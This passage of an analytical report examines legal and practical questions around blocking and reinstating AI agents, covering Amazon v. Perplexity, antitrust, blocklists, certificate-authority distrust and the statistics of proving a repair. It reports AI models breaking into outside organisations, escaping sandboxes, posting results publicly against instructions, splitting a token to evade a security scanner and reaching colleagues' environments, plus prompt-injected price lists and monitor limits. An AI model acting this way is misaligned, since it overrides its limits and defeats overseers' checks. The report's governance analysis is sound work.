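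*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is the most relevant precedent for agents. Power Ventures combined people's social media accounts on one page, and Facebook users had given it access to theirs. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals, which covers California and other western states, held that Facebook could still withdraw that access. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the ruling as finding that continued access after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorised. EU countries must likewise make it a crime to enter a computer system intentionally and without right, at least when the intruder gets past a security measure.

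*Trespass to chattels* is interference with someone's movable property, which can include a server. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a court ordered an auction-comparison site to stop sending a crawler that generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. But in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had emailed tens of thousands of its staff, because the emails didn't damage its servers or impair how they worked. A flood of requests from a malfunctioning agent could therefore be trespass, but a single infected price list probably isn't unless it stops the manufacturer's systems from working.

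### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important case on AI agents so far concerns Comet, a web browser that Perplexity released in 2025. Its built-in agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon through the user's account. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026) describes how it works. The browser on the user's computer loads Amazon's page. The Assistant then takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next. Amazon objected that Comet did not disclose when the agent was in control. It wanted Comet to do so in its *user-agent string*, the label a browser sends to each website. This would also have made the agent easy to block.

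Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products access. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that Perplexity got around it within 24 hours with a new version of Comet. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the label after Amazon's first successful block. In an October 31 letter, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome, identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them. In November, Amazon sued under the CFAA and a similar California statute.

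On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found that Amazon would probably win because Perplexity had the users' permission but not Amazon's. To meet the $5,000 threshold, she counted the hours Amazon's staff had spent on tools to detect and block Comet. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, the order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems and required Perplexity to destroy data obtained there. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

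On August 4, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Smith's opinion for the three judges depends on who accessed Amazon's computers. Under the CFAA, only a person or company can access a computer, so the Assistant cannot. On the evidence before the court, the user's browser contacted Amazon's servers and Perplexity's servers never did so directly. The judges therefore concluded that the user accessed Amazon, with the Assistant as a tool. They added that the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, so courts must resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's reading, ordinary customers who let an agent shop for them could also have been guilty of helping to commit a crime.

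The judges found little evidence of harm either. Amazon argued that the Assistant might choose a poor price or delivery option, but the judges considered this too abstract. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon's. A company that asks a court to exclude an agent on safety grounds should therefore bring records of harm on its own systems.

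Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026).

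In the latest ruling, on December 1, the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August decision depended on which computer contacted Amazon's servers, so versions of the software that work differently may lead to different results.

### Whether the user's permission is enough

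Judge Chesney held that an agent needs the platform's permission as well as the user's. The Ninth Circuit did not decide who could authorise access, because Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers. *Power Ventures* therefore still applies when a company itself accesses a platform's systems, and users' consent does not protect that company once the platform has told it to stop. An agent that runs on its developer's servers and logs in to the platform from there is much closer to *Power Ventures* than to Comet. Smith also left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself would count as accessing Amazon's servers.

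The ruling would hardly help the supplier in the earlier example. The supplier runs the purchasing agent for its own benefit, so it is both the agent's user and its operator, and it would be hard to argue that anyone else was accessing the manufacturer's systems.

Intent is a harder question, since the CFAA covers only intentional access. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. If an agent is only a tool, a court would have to find that the people who ran it intended the access, and they may not have known what it was doing. A claim for negligence or breach of contract, which the August ruling leaves open, can succeed without proof that anyone intended a break-in.

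Perplexity did not win a right to enter Amazon's store either. The judges noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms for users, and Amazon soon did so against another company. On September 20 it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Constantin reports that shoppers saw a message that unauthorised agents violated Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Contract law has limits here, because Amazon's customers accepted the terms but Meta may not have accepted them for Muse. To sue Meta, Amazon might therefore have to argue that Meta induced customers to break their agreements.

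### Refusing together

A company has much less freedom when it acts with its competitors. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include a *group boycott*, where firms agree not to deal with someone. Courts condemn some boycotts automatically and judge the rest under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

The leading case on which approach to use is *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A bulk-buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops expelled one member, Pacific, without notice, a hearing or an explanation. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative, but it lost its share of the profits. The Supreme Court held that the lack of a hearing did not make the expulsion automatically illegal, disagreeing with a lower court. For the expulsion to be automatically illegal, Pacific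 first had to show that the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something that firms needed to compete effectively.

On this reasoning, a small marketplace with many competitors could expel the supplier's agent under its members' common rules without much risk. The risk is greater for the ten platforms in the previous section's example. If five of them agree to suspend a developer that competes with them and cannot do business without them, a court could find the agreement to be an illegal boycott.

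A restriction can be illegal even if its motive is good. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress manufacturers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal and would have been even if the copying had broken the law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Court rejected engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. Platforms could defend a restriction by arguing that it makes their services safer and therefore more attractive, but not by arguing that competition itself is too dangerous.

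A pending lawsuit may show how courts apply these rules to AI safety. On September 18, 2026, paying users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept each company's right to slow down on its own and object only to an agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that the government issue a narrow waiver for some safety discussions. In November, a judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from what appears to be the same case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). An agreement among developers to exclude a rival's agents would invite the same objection, although this suit is not about refusing agents.

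Sharing facts carries much less legal risk than agreeing on a penalty. In 2014, US antitrust authorities said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. If the manufacturer sends the infected passage to other buyers and each decides alone how to respond, the companies have not agreed to boycott anyone. They should avoid discussing prices or who will take over the supplier's customers.

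EU law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Firms can defend such an agreement by showing that consumers share its benefits, that the restriction is indispensable and that substantial competition remains. An agreed 24-hour hold on messages that carry an attack would be easier to defend than an open-ended boycott of the operator.

### When a dominant firm must deal

U.S. law seldom requires even a monopolist to deal with a rival. An exception was *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which a company that owned three of Aspen's four ski areas ended a profitable joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It refused to sell lift tickets to its rival even at full price, which suggested that it was giving up sales to weaken a competitor. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court described *Aspen Skiing* as at or near the outer boundary of liability.

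EU law imposes broader duties. Under *Bronner* (1998), a dominant firm had to share a facility if access was indispensable to a rival, refusal would eliminate competition and the firm had no objective justification. In February 2025, the Court of Justice relaxed this test for platforms designed to work with other companies' products. Google had refused to make a car-charging app from the energy company Enel work with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps in cars. The Court held that such a refusal could be abusive even if the app could succeed without access, but accepted that a platform's owner could refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or integrity. The owner of a dominant platform could use this defence against an agent that spreads prompt infections if it had evidence of the danger.

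The EU's Digital Markets Act adds duties for *gatekeepers*, very large platform companies designated by the European Commission, including Amazon, Apple and Meta. A gatekeeper must let other companies' products work with the same operating system or virtual assistant features that its own products use. It may protect the system's integrity only through measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate, and it must justify them. This standard resembles the proportional restriction that Pattison and colleagues want for agents generally.

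The Act contains no general duty to admit shopping agents to an online store. Users can require a gatekeeper to pass their data to a third party of their choice. This might let an agent study their past orders, but not place new ones. It is unclear how far the Act's other duties apply to agents. The manufacturer is not a gatekeeper, so none of these duties applies to it.

### Liability for blocklists

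An operator that loses business because it appears on a blocklist may sue whoever keeps the list. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act gives companies immunity from many civil claims when they provide tools for restricting material they consider objectionable. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit found Kaspersky immune after its security software blocked programs from Zango, an online advertising company.

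*Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019) narrowed that protection. The two companies sell competing security software, and Malwarebytes had started labelling Enigma's programs as potentially unwanted. Enigma alleged that Malwarebytes did this to hurt a competitor, and the Ninth Circuit held that the immunity does not cover blocking for anticompetitive reasons. In 2023, the court added that "malicious" and "threat" could be statements of fact, which a competitor could try to prove false. A list of agents is therefore safer if each entry describes a specific event, such as "sent a price list containing a hidden instruction on May 4", and does not call the operator malicious.

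It is unsettled whether Section 230 covers blocking agents. The statute refers to access to "material", a term that fits an agent's messages better than its purchases.

In *e360 v. Spamhaus*, a blocklist operator ended up owing only $3, but because it had lost by default, the courts never examined whether its listing was lawful. The email marketing company e360 sued after Spamhaus listed it as a spammer. Spamhaus, which was based in Britain, argued that the US court had no authority over it and stopped defending itself. e360 won by default, and the court awarded it $11.7 million in damages. An appeals court threw out the award and told the trial judge to examine the losses properly. He then awarded $27,002, which the appeals court cut to $3 in 2011 because e360 had not proved its losses.

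EU law has no close equivalent of this immunity. Anyone who keeps a list in the EU has to consider each country's rules on defamation and unfair competition, as well as data-protection law if an entry identifies a person.

### Telling a safety measure from the exclusion of a rival

A company can have both security and competitive motives for blocking another company's agents. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, which would be security concerns. Meta says Muse cannot see people's passwords. But according to Constantin, Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, and Amazon has offered its own agents since 2025. A court or regulator would need to know whether Amazon would have blocked Muse if security had been its only concern.

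A block is more likely to be a genuine safety measure if it rests on evidence the company had when imposing it and applies equally to the company's own agents and partners' agents with the same fault. It should also cover little beyond the dangerous function and end once the operator has repaired the fault. If Amazon's own agents stored login details in the same way and Amazon did not restrict them, its security argument would be much weaker.

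Three decisions of 2026 look similar to restrictions on harmful agents but were refusals to supply a model.

| Company and date | What it withheld | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google, February | Access for subscribers who had connected OpenClaw through the login for its coding tool Antigravity | Heavy use that degraded the service for others |
| Anthropic, April | Use of flat-rate Claude subscriptions with OpenClaw and similar tools | Usage that the subscriptions were not designed for |
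| OpenAI, August | Future access to its models for Cursor, a maker of coding software | SpaceX's purchase of Cursor |

None of these companies was responding to harm by an agent. Anthropic's customers could keep using OpenClaw with Claude if they paid for what they used. This fits a concern about capacity rather than safety, because charging users more would not make a dangerous agent safer. The option to pay also makes an intent to exclude OpenClaw a weaker explanation, though a competitor might suspect one because OpenClaw's creator had joined OpenAI in February.

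OpenAI decided to cut off Cursor because Cursor's owner, SpaceX, also owns a rival AI developer. Repairing Cursor's software would not have changed that. OpenAI announced the decision on August 28 and proposed November 12 as the cut-off date, which gave Cursor about 11 weeks to prepare. That notice period would be far too long for an emergency block, but it suits a commercial decision that puts nobody in immediate danger. Cursor could turn to other models, so it would have trouble showing that OpenAI had a legal duty to supply it.

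### What to agree before an incident

The manufacturer has less freedom to block a supplier's agent if it has a contract with that supplier, because the block could itself be a breach. In most US states, a party to a sale of goods that has reasonable grounds to doubt the other's performance may demand assurance in writing. It may suspend its own performance while it waits, if that is commercially reasonable. The UN convention on international sales contains a similar right. But both rules concern whether the other side will perform the contract, and a supplier with an infected agent may still deliver every part on time. A contract clause that specifically permits the block avoids a dispute over whether these rules apply.

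The terms below, with invented time limits, would cover the infected price list.

| Subject | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Triggers | A hidden instruction in a message, use of a stolen credential, or an order that the supplier disowns |
| Notice | A call to a named person within an hour of the block, and written reasons within two days |
| Interim suspension | An immediate hold of up to three days, with pending deals frozen and payment still due for goods already delivered |
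| Evidence | Agent logs kept for a year, with the relevant entries handed over within three days of a request |
| Appeal | A decision within ten days by an expert whom both firms chose in advance |
| Liability | No compensation for a short hold in good faith, but compensation for a longer suspension that proves mistaken |

The liability term affects how carefully the manufacturer decides whether to suspend a supplier. In the earlier example, a six-month suspension would cost an innocent supplier $300,000 and prevent $100,000 of harm if the supplier was responsible. If the manufacturer pays nothing for a mistake, it has a reason to suspend a supplier that is only 10% likely to be responsible, because it saves $10,000 on average and the supplier bears any loss. If it must fully compensate an innocent supplier, it gains on average only when the supplier is more than 75% likely to be responsible,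 which matches the standard of proof set earlier for this suspension.

However, if the manufacturer had to pay full compensation for every mistaken block, it could act too slowly in an emergency. A quick block also protects the haulage company and other buyers, who would pay nothing if the block proved mistaken. This is a good reason not to require compensation for short holds.

EU platforms that connect businesses with consumers are less free to write their own terms. A 2019 regulation requires them to give a business reasons for suspending it and, normally, 30 days' notice before ending all service to it. The European Commission proposed repealing the regulation in 2025, so a platform needs to check whether these duties still apply.

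### What public authorities can order

The United States has no federal regulator with general power to recall an AI model, so public authorities there rely mainly on older laws. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it made misleading statements about safety. The court has not yet decided whether these allegations are true.

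The EU AI Act gives authorities more direct powers. The European Commission can demand information from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

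National authorities supervise most AI systems built on these models, including agents. If a system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules, the authorities can order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it, usually within 15 working days. If the company does not comply, they can prohibit or restrict the system in their own country. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or later, which limits what authorities can enforce for now.

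The Act might not have covered much of the July attack. The research model that did most of the damage was not on the market, and the Act exempts research and testing before release. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether an internal test counts as real-world testing when its agents escape onto the internet.

Even where the Act applies, it has no procedure for deciding whether one company should refuse another's agents. A harmed company can complain to an authority, but it has to decide for itself whether to block the agent in the meantime. An order to withdraw the supplier's agent would go to the company responsible for that agent, and the manufacturer could still decide how to treat the supplier's messages. If an authority allowed the agent back on the market, the manufacturer could keep its block in place unless a contract or competition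 law required it to resume dealings.

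## Lifting the restriction

Suppose the manufacturer suspended the supplier's agent three weeks ago, and the supplier now reports that it has repaired the fault. If the manufacturer lifts the suspension too early, the fault can harm it again. If it waits too long, both firms lose trade, and other operators learn that repairing a fault gains them nothing. The manufacturer therefore needs to decide how the suspension can end, ideally on the day the suspension begins.

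### Four ways a restriction can end

| Ending | Who has to prove what | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The manufacturer must justify any extension | The fault outlasts the restriction, or the manufacturer renews it out of habit |
| Proof of repair | The supplier must show that the fault is gone | The supplier offers only promises, or the manufacturer keeps raising its demands |
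| Appeal | The manufacturer must defend its original decision | The supplier cannot see the evidence, or the ruling comes too late to help |
| Staged return | The supplier must meet each condition, and the manufacturer must then widen its access | The early stages never use the function that failed |

Expiry suits short measures based on weak evidence, such as a one-day quarantine, because an innocent supplier regains access without doing anything. But waiting does not fix a faulty agent, and a hostile operator can wait until the restriction ends. Inactivity need not improve an agent's reputation score. In the formula that Johnson uses, the score is *α / (α + β)*, where *α* roughly counts the agent's good outcomes and *β* its bad ones. Both numbers shrink by the same proportion while the agent is inactive. An agent with 80 good outcomes and 20 bad ones has a score of 0.8, and after a long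 absence those numbers might fall to 40 and 10. The score is still 0.8, but it rests on less evidence, so new conduct changes it faster.

A suspension based on strong evidence should usually end when the supplier proves it has fixed the agent. The supplier has to provide the proof because it controls the agent and most of the records. In return, the manufacturer should state in advance what proof it will accept, so that it can't keep adding tests each time the supplier passes one.

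A supplier whose agent was not at fault has nothing to repair, so it needs a way to appeal. The manufacturer should have to justify the suspension to someone who did not take part in the decision. The two firms' contract can name that person and set a deadline. Johnson's rules for resubmitting rejected material to a shared knowledge base suggest how to prevent endless appeals. A contributor has to wait a minimum period, bring new evidence or a substantial revision, and stay within a maximum number of attempts. But a supplier with fresh proof of its innocence should not have to wait.

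The comparison of costs that justified the suspension can also show when to end it. Suppose another month of suspension would cost the two firms $50,000 if the supplier has repaired its agent, and would prevent $200,000 of harm if it has not. The manufacturer should continue only if the probability that the fault remains is above:

*50,000 / (50,000 + 200,000) = 20%*

### What could count as proof of repair

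The most useful evidence is an explanation of the cause that other people can check. If the supplier's agent copied the malicious passage from a web page into a free-text field, the software company can remove the field and show that the passage no longer gets through. Without an explanation, nobody knows whether a change fixed the fault or only one symptom.

One way to test an explanation is to reintroduce the suspected cause and see whether the fault returns. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such an experiment. Anthropic suspected that flawed training tasks, which rewarded models for cheating, had contributed to its models' break-ins at outside organisations, so it trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the version from before this training did not misbehave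 to the same degree. This is good evidence that cheating in training can cause such conduct. But another language model simulated the results of every action, and Anthropic does not believe that cheating was the only cause of the real incidents.

A supplier can also offer a changed model or a new safeguard, such as a monitor. Retraining a model may remove its tendency to do harm, whereas a monitor is meant to catch the harm and leaves the tendency in place. A monitor can be enough, but only if it runs wherever the agent runs, so the manufacturer should ask whether the supplier could switch the monitor off.

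An outside evaluator is more credible than the supplier's own staff, but no evaluator can test every situation. In its assessment of the same break-ins, Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a faulty hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted scope. The manufacturer could similarly ask the supplier's agent to quote for a part the supplier does not stock. An agent that invents a price or searches a rival's quotes has failed, however many ordinary requests it handles correctly.

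An agent's record of good conduct is weak evidence of how it will behave on a new model version, even if its name and credential stay the same. The supplier should have to announce version changes so that the manufacturer can rerun the tests it built from the original incident, lower the agent's limits and start a new count of clean transactions.

### How little a clean record proves

The earlier rule that *n* clean transactions put the failure rate *p* below about *3/n* at 95% confidence assumes that every transaction carries the same independent risk. The chance of *n* clean transactions in a row is then *(1 − p)ⁿ*, and the limit is the rate that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

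*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

With 300 clean transactions, *p* could still be about 1%.

| Clean transactions | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures in the next 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A rare fault will usually survive a short test. If the unrepaired agent misbehaves once in 1,000 transactions, it has a 74% chance of completing 300 without a failure. Suppose the manufacturer starts out thinking that the repair is as likely to have failed as to have worked. After 300 clean transactions, the probability that the fault remains is:

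*0.74 / (1 + 0.74) ≈ 43%*

This is still far above the 20% at which the suspension should end, and reaching 20% would take almost 1,400 clean transactions. A convincing account of the cause can make most of those transactions unnecessary. If the account persuaded the manufacturer from the start that the repair was 80% likely to have worked, the agent would already be at the threshold.

Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. An agent that fails on 1% of transactions has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-transaction test. If the supplier can retake the test 14 times and report only the best result, the agent has an even chance of passing at least once. The manufacturer therefore needs to see the results of every attempt.

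The calculation also assumes that someone would notice a failure. If reviewers catch only half of all failures, 300 apparently clean transactions are compatible with a failure rate of about 2%. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House, points out that the company's earliest break-in happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic's history looked clean until it began to review its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

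Transactions are also not independent. Three hundred copies of the same test message provide little more evidence than one, and a fault that occurs only when the supplier closes its monthly accounts may not appear in two weeks of testing. An attacker can also behave well until the limits rise. More transactions of the same kind would not solve these problems, so the manufacturer has to vary the tests and keep some limits in place afterwards.

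### How browser makers withdrew trust from certificate issuers

Browser makers have faced a similar decision several times. When someone visits a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that its encryption key belongs to that web address. Companies called certificate authorities issue these statements, and browser makers keep lists of the authorities their browsers trust. A careless authority could let a criminal pose as the bank. But if a browser stops trusting that authority, users see warnings on every website that uses the authority's certificates, and most of those websites' owners have done nothing wrong.

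In 2011, an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google's websites that someone used to spy on people in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July but did not tell the browser makers, who learned of it in late August. They soon stopped trusting all its certificates, old and new, because nobody could be sure of having found every false one. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September, so the browser makers never had to decide whether to trust it again.

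Symantec received much more time. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) traces the case to a public complaint on January 19, 2017, about certificates that broke the industry's rules. An investigation found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known about their security weaknesses for some time. After a long public debate, the Chrome team and other specialists agreed on a plan in late July.

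| Planned date | Stage |
|---|---|
| October 24, 2017 | Chrome starts to warn website developers about certificates that will lose trust first |
| December 1, 2017 | DigiCert, another authority, takes over issuing, and new certificates from Symantec's old systems no longer qualify |
| April 17, 2018 | Chrome rejects Symantec certificates issued before June 1, 2016 |
| October 23, 2018 | Chrome rejects the remaining certificates from the old systems |

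Chrome stopped trusting the oldest certificates first because they carried the most risk, according to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*. It continued to trust a few authorities that operated under Symantec's name but had independent management and audits. Google (2018) also let companies postpone the change on their own computers until January 1, 2019.

The plan allowed Symantec to regain trust by rebuilding its systems while an independent company issued certificates for it. Symantec instead sold its certificate business to DigiCert, so its customers could get trusted certificates again, but its own systems never regained trust.

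Broken promises were the main problem in Entrust's case. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked the company for a report by June 7, 2024, with measurable targets and a timeline. Entrust submitted a report and then a revised version. On June 27, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting Entrust's new certificates. In *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, Dickson (2024) gives reasons including deliberate rule violations, late and incomplete incident reports, and a failure to understand root causes. He found the second report only superficially better and compared its commitments to earlier ones that had not led to improvement.

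Mozilla reached the same conclusion on July 31. *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* (Wilson, 2024) explains that Entrust's new commitments closely resembled those it had made in 2020 and then broken. To regain trust, a certificate authority would have to account candidly for its failures and their causes, present a detailed and credible plan, and make commitments that outsiders could measure.

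This time the browser makers let certificates issued before a cut-off date work until they expired. Chrome's cut-off was originally October 31, but Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) moved it to November 11 to match a major Chrome release. Apple's was November 15, according to the competing authority DigiCert, and Mozilla's was November 30. A participant in Mozilla's discussion warned that with different dates, a website could pass its owner's test in one browser and then fail in another. Certificates could last at most 398 days, so SSLMate calculates that the last ones Firefox accepted would expire by January 2, 2026. A website owner could therefore buy a new Entrust certificate just before the cut-off and use it for about 13 months.

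Chrome and Firefox also dated certificates differently. Firefox used the issue date that the authority writes in the certificate, which a dishonest authority could backdate. Chrome used a timestamp from a separate public log, which is much harder to fake.

In *Restoring Trust*, Wilkinson (2024) told Entrust's customers that the company was committed to getting back onto Chrome's list. Meanwhile, Entrust arranged to check the identities of certificate buyers for another authority, SSL.com. Mozilla supported this because SSL.com would issue the certificates and be responsible for any incident. In 2025, Entrust sold its public certificate business to another authority, Sectigo, and, like Symantec, left the market without regaining trust in its own systems.

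### What carries over to agents

As the Entrust case shows, the manufacturer can judge a supplier's repair plan by comparing it with the supplier's earlier promises. If the supplier promised better filtering after a previous incident and now promises it again, the manufacturer has little reason to trust the second promise without evidence that something has changed. The SSL.com arrangement also fits this case, since a reliable broker could run the supplier's agent and answer for its conduct while the supplier rebuilds its own system.

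The treatment of old certificates is harder to copy, because a sound certificate stays sound after the authority issues it, while an agent keeps acting after it is approved. The manufacturer can honour a sale that the two firms completed before the suspension, but an agent that it approved before the suspension could still send another infected price list. The exemption should therefore cover past deals but not running agents.

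Google's 13-month rule for Symantec is a better model for agents with long records. Google let new certificates rely on identity checks that Symantec had already made, but made those certificates expire sooner. The manufacturer could likewise accept the supplier's old test results for a limited time while an evaluator repeats the tests.

The certificate system also has advantages that restrictions on agents lack. Its written rules make many violations easy to verify, and certificate authorities report incidents on a public forum where anyone can compare them. An agent's fault, by contrast, may show up only occasionally, and its operator may keep the records private. A handful of browser makers also decide which certificate authorities most of the web trusts, whereas each company that blocks the supplier's agent decides for itself whether to lift the block. A supplier that has repaired its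 agent might have to prove it dozens of times, unless the companies agree to accept the same evaluator's report.

Website owners could also replace an Entrust certificate with another authority's without changing their website, whereas replacing the model inside an agent can change what the agent does. The long notice that made sense for Symantec's customers may suit operators who need time to test a new model, but not when an agent is still causing harm.

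### Restored access in 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 18 days. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic on June 12 to obtain a licence before giving foreign nationals either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The restriction followed a reported weakness rather than harm by an agent, but the case shows how hard it is to end a restriction that has no stated conditions.

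The order applied "until further notice" and gave no reason, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the News Times (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called for a transparent process based on technical facts. This objection served as an appeal, but the two sides settled the matter through negotiation. Fortune (2026) reports that officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. This condition required Anthropic to prove it had done so but did not define what proof would be enough.

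Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5 on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that his department had assessed the risk of the model reaching the wrong people. Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, because a short list of known users can partly substitute for safeguards. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

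Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic reports that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The company also committed to giving the government earlier access to new models, sharing information about misuse, supporting joint research and working towards common industry standards.

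A persistent attacker can still get past a 99% block rate. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 300 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic replies that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. In its tests, several weaker models also identified the same software flaws as Fable 5. If so, the restriction prevented little harm, and a working appeal might have ended it sooner. But Anthropic had an interest in that finding. Semafor also reports that officials worried about a Mythos partner's links to China, which a classifier would not address, so it is unclear which of Anthropic's steps persuaded the government.

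Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate bypasses by how much capability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack and how easy they are to find. If governments adopted a scale like this, a future order could specify the score at which it would end.

In the year's other two examples, the company restricted its own activity and decided when to resume it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. The model was asked to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and also posted them publicly on GitHub. In another task, it split a login token into two pieces to get it past a security scanner. OpenAI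 paused internal access to the model.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the observed failures into tests and trained the model to keep track of instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it, which matters because each step can look harmless on its own. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model tried to enter other employees' computing environments. The manufacturer would be unlikely to consider this minor if a supplier's agent did it.

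Replaying an incident is a sensible test, but the model may behave differently the second time. If it does not misbehave, the replay does not show whether the monitor would catch misbehavior. OpenAI also reported several weeks without serious circumvention, but it did not give the number of tasks in that period, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate.

After its models' break-ins, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, then resumed them after asking its partners to follow new practices. By default, partners use a sandbox with no internet access and, before testing, have the model look for ways out under close supervision. They also check that each exercise has a solution, tell the model explicitly what is off limits and monitor it as it works. Anthropic's internal evaluations resumed with a classifier that can block an escape attempt before it happens.

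Anthropic resumed the tests before it had finished investigating why its models acted as they did, and while it was still planning an independent review with METR. The new measures are therefore evidence that containment has improved, not that the models have been fixed. This evidence is a reasonable basis for resuming tests in a sealed environment, but a weak one for giving the same models open access to other companies' systems. Anthropic made a similar distinction in its training, where it kept some high-risk tasks on hold until staff could review them or an improved classifier was ready.

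A review can fail even when its conditions are clear. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the tasks and reinstated those only after fixing them. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer. The manufacturer should therefore record who dismisses a warning and why, and have a second person check some of those decisions.

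### A schedule for the suspended purchasing agent

Suppose the supplier has explained how the malicious passage got into its price list, installed a new version of its agent and passed an outside evaluator's tests. The manufacturer could then restore access, with the agent sending prices and orders in a fixed format throughout.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for the next step | Trigger for reversal |
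|---|---|---|---|
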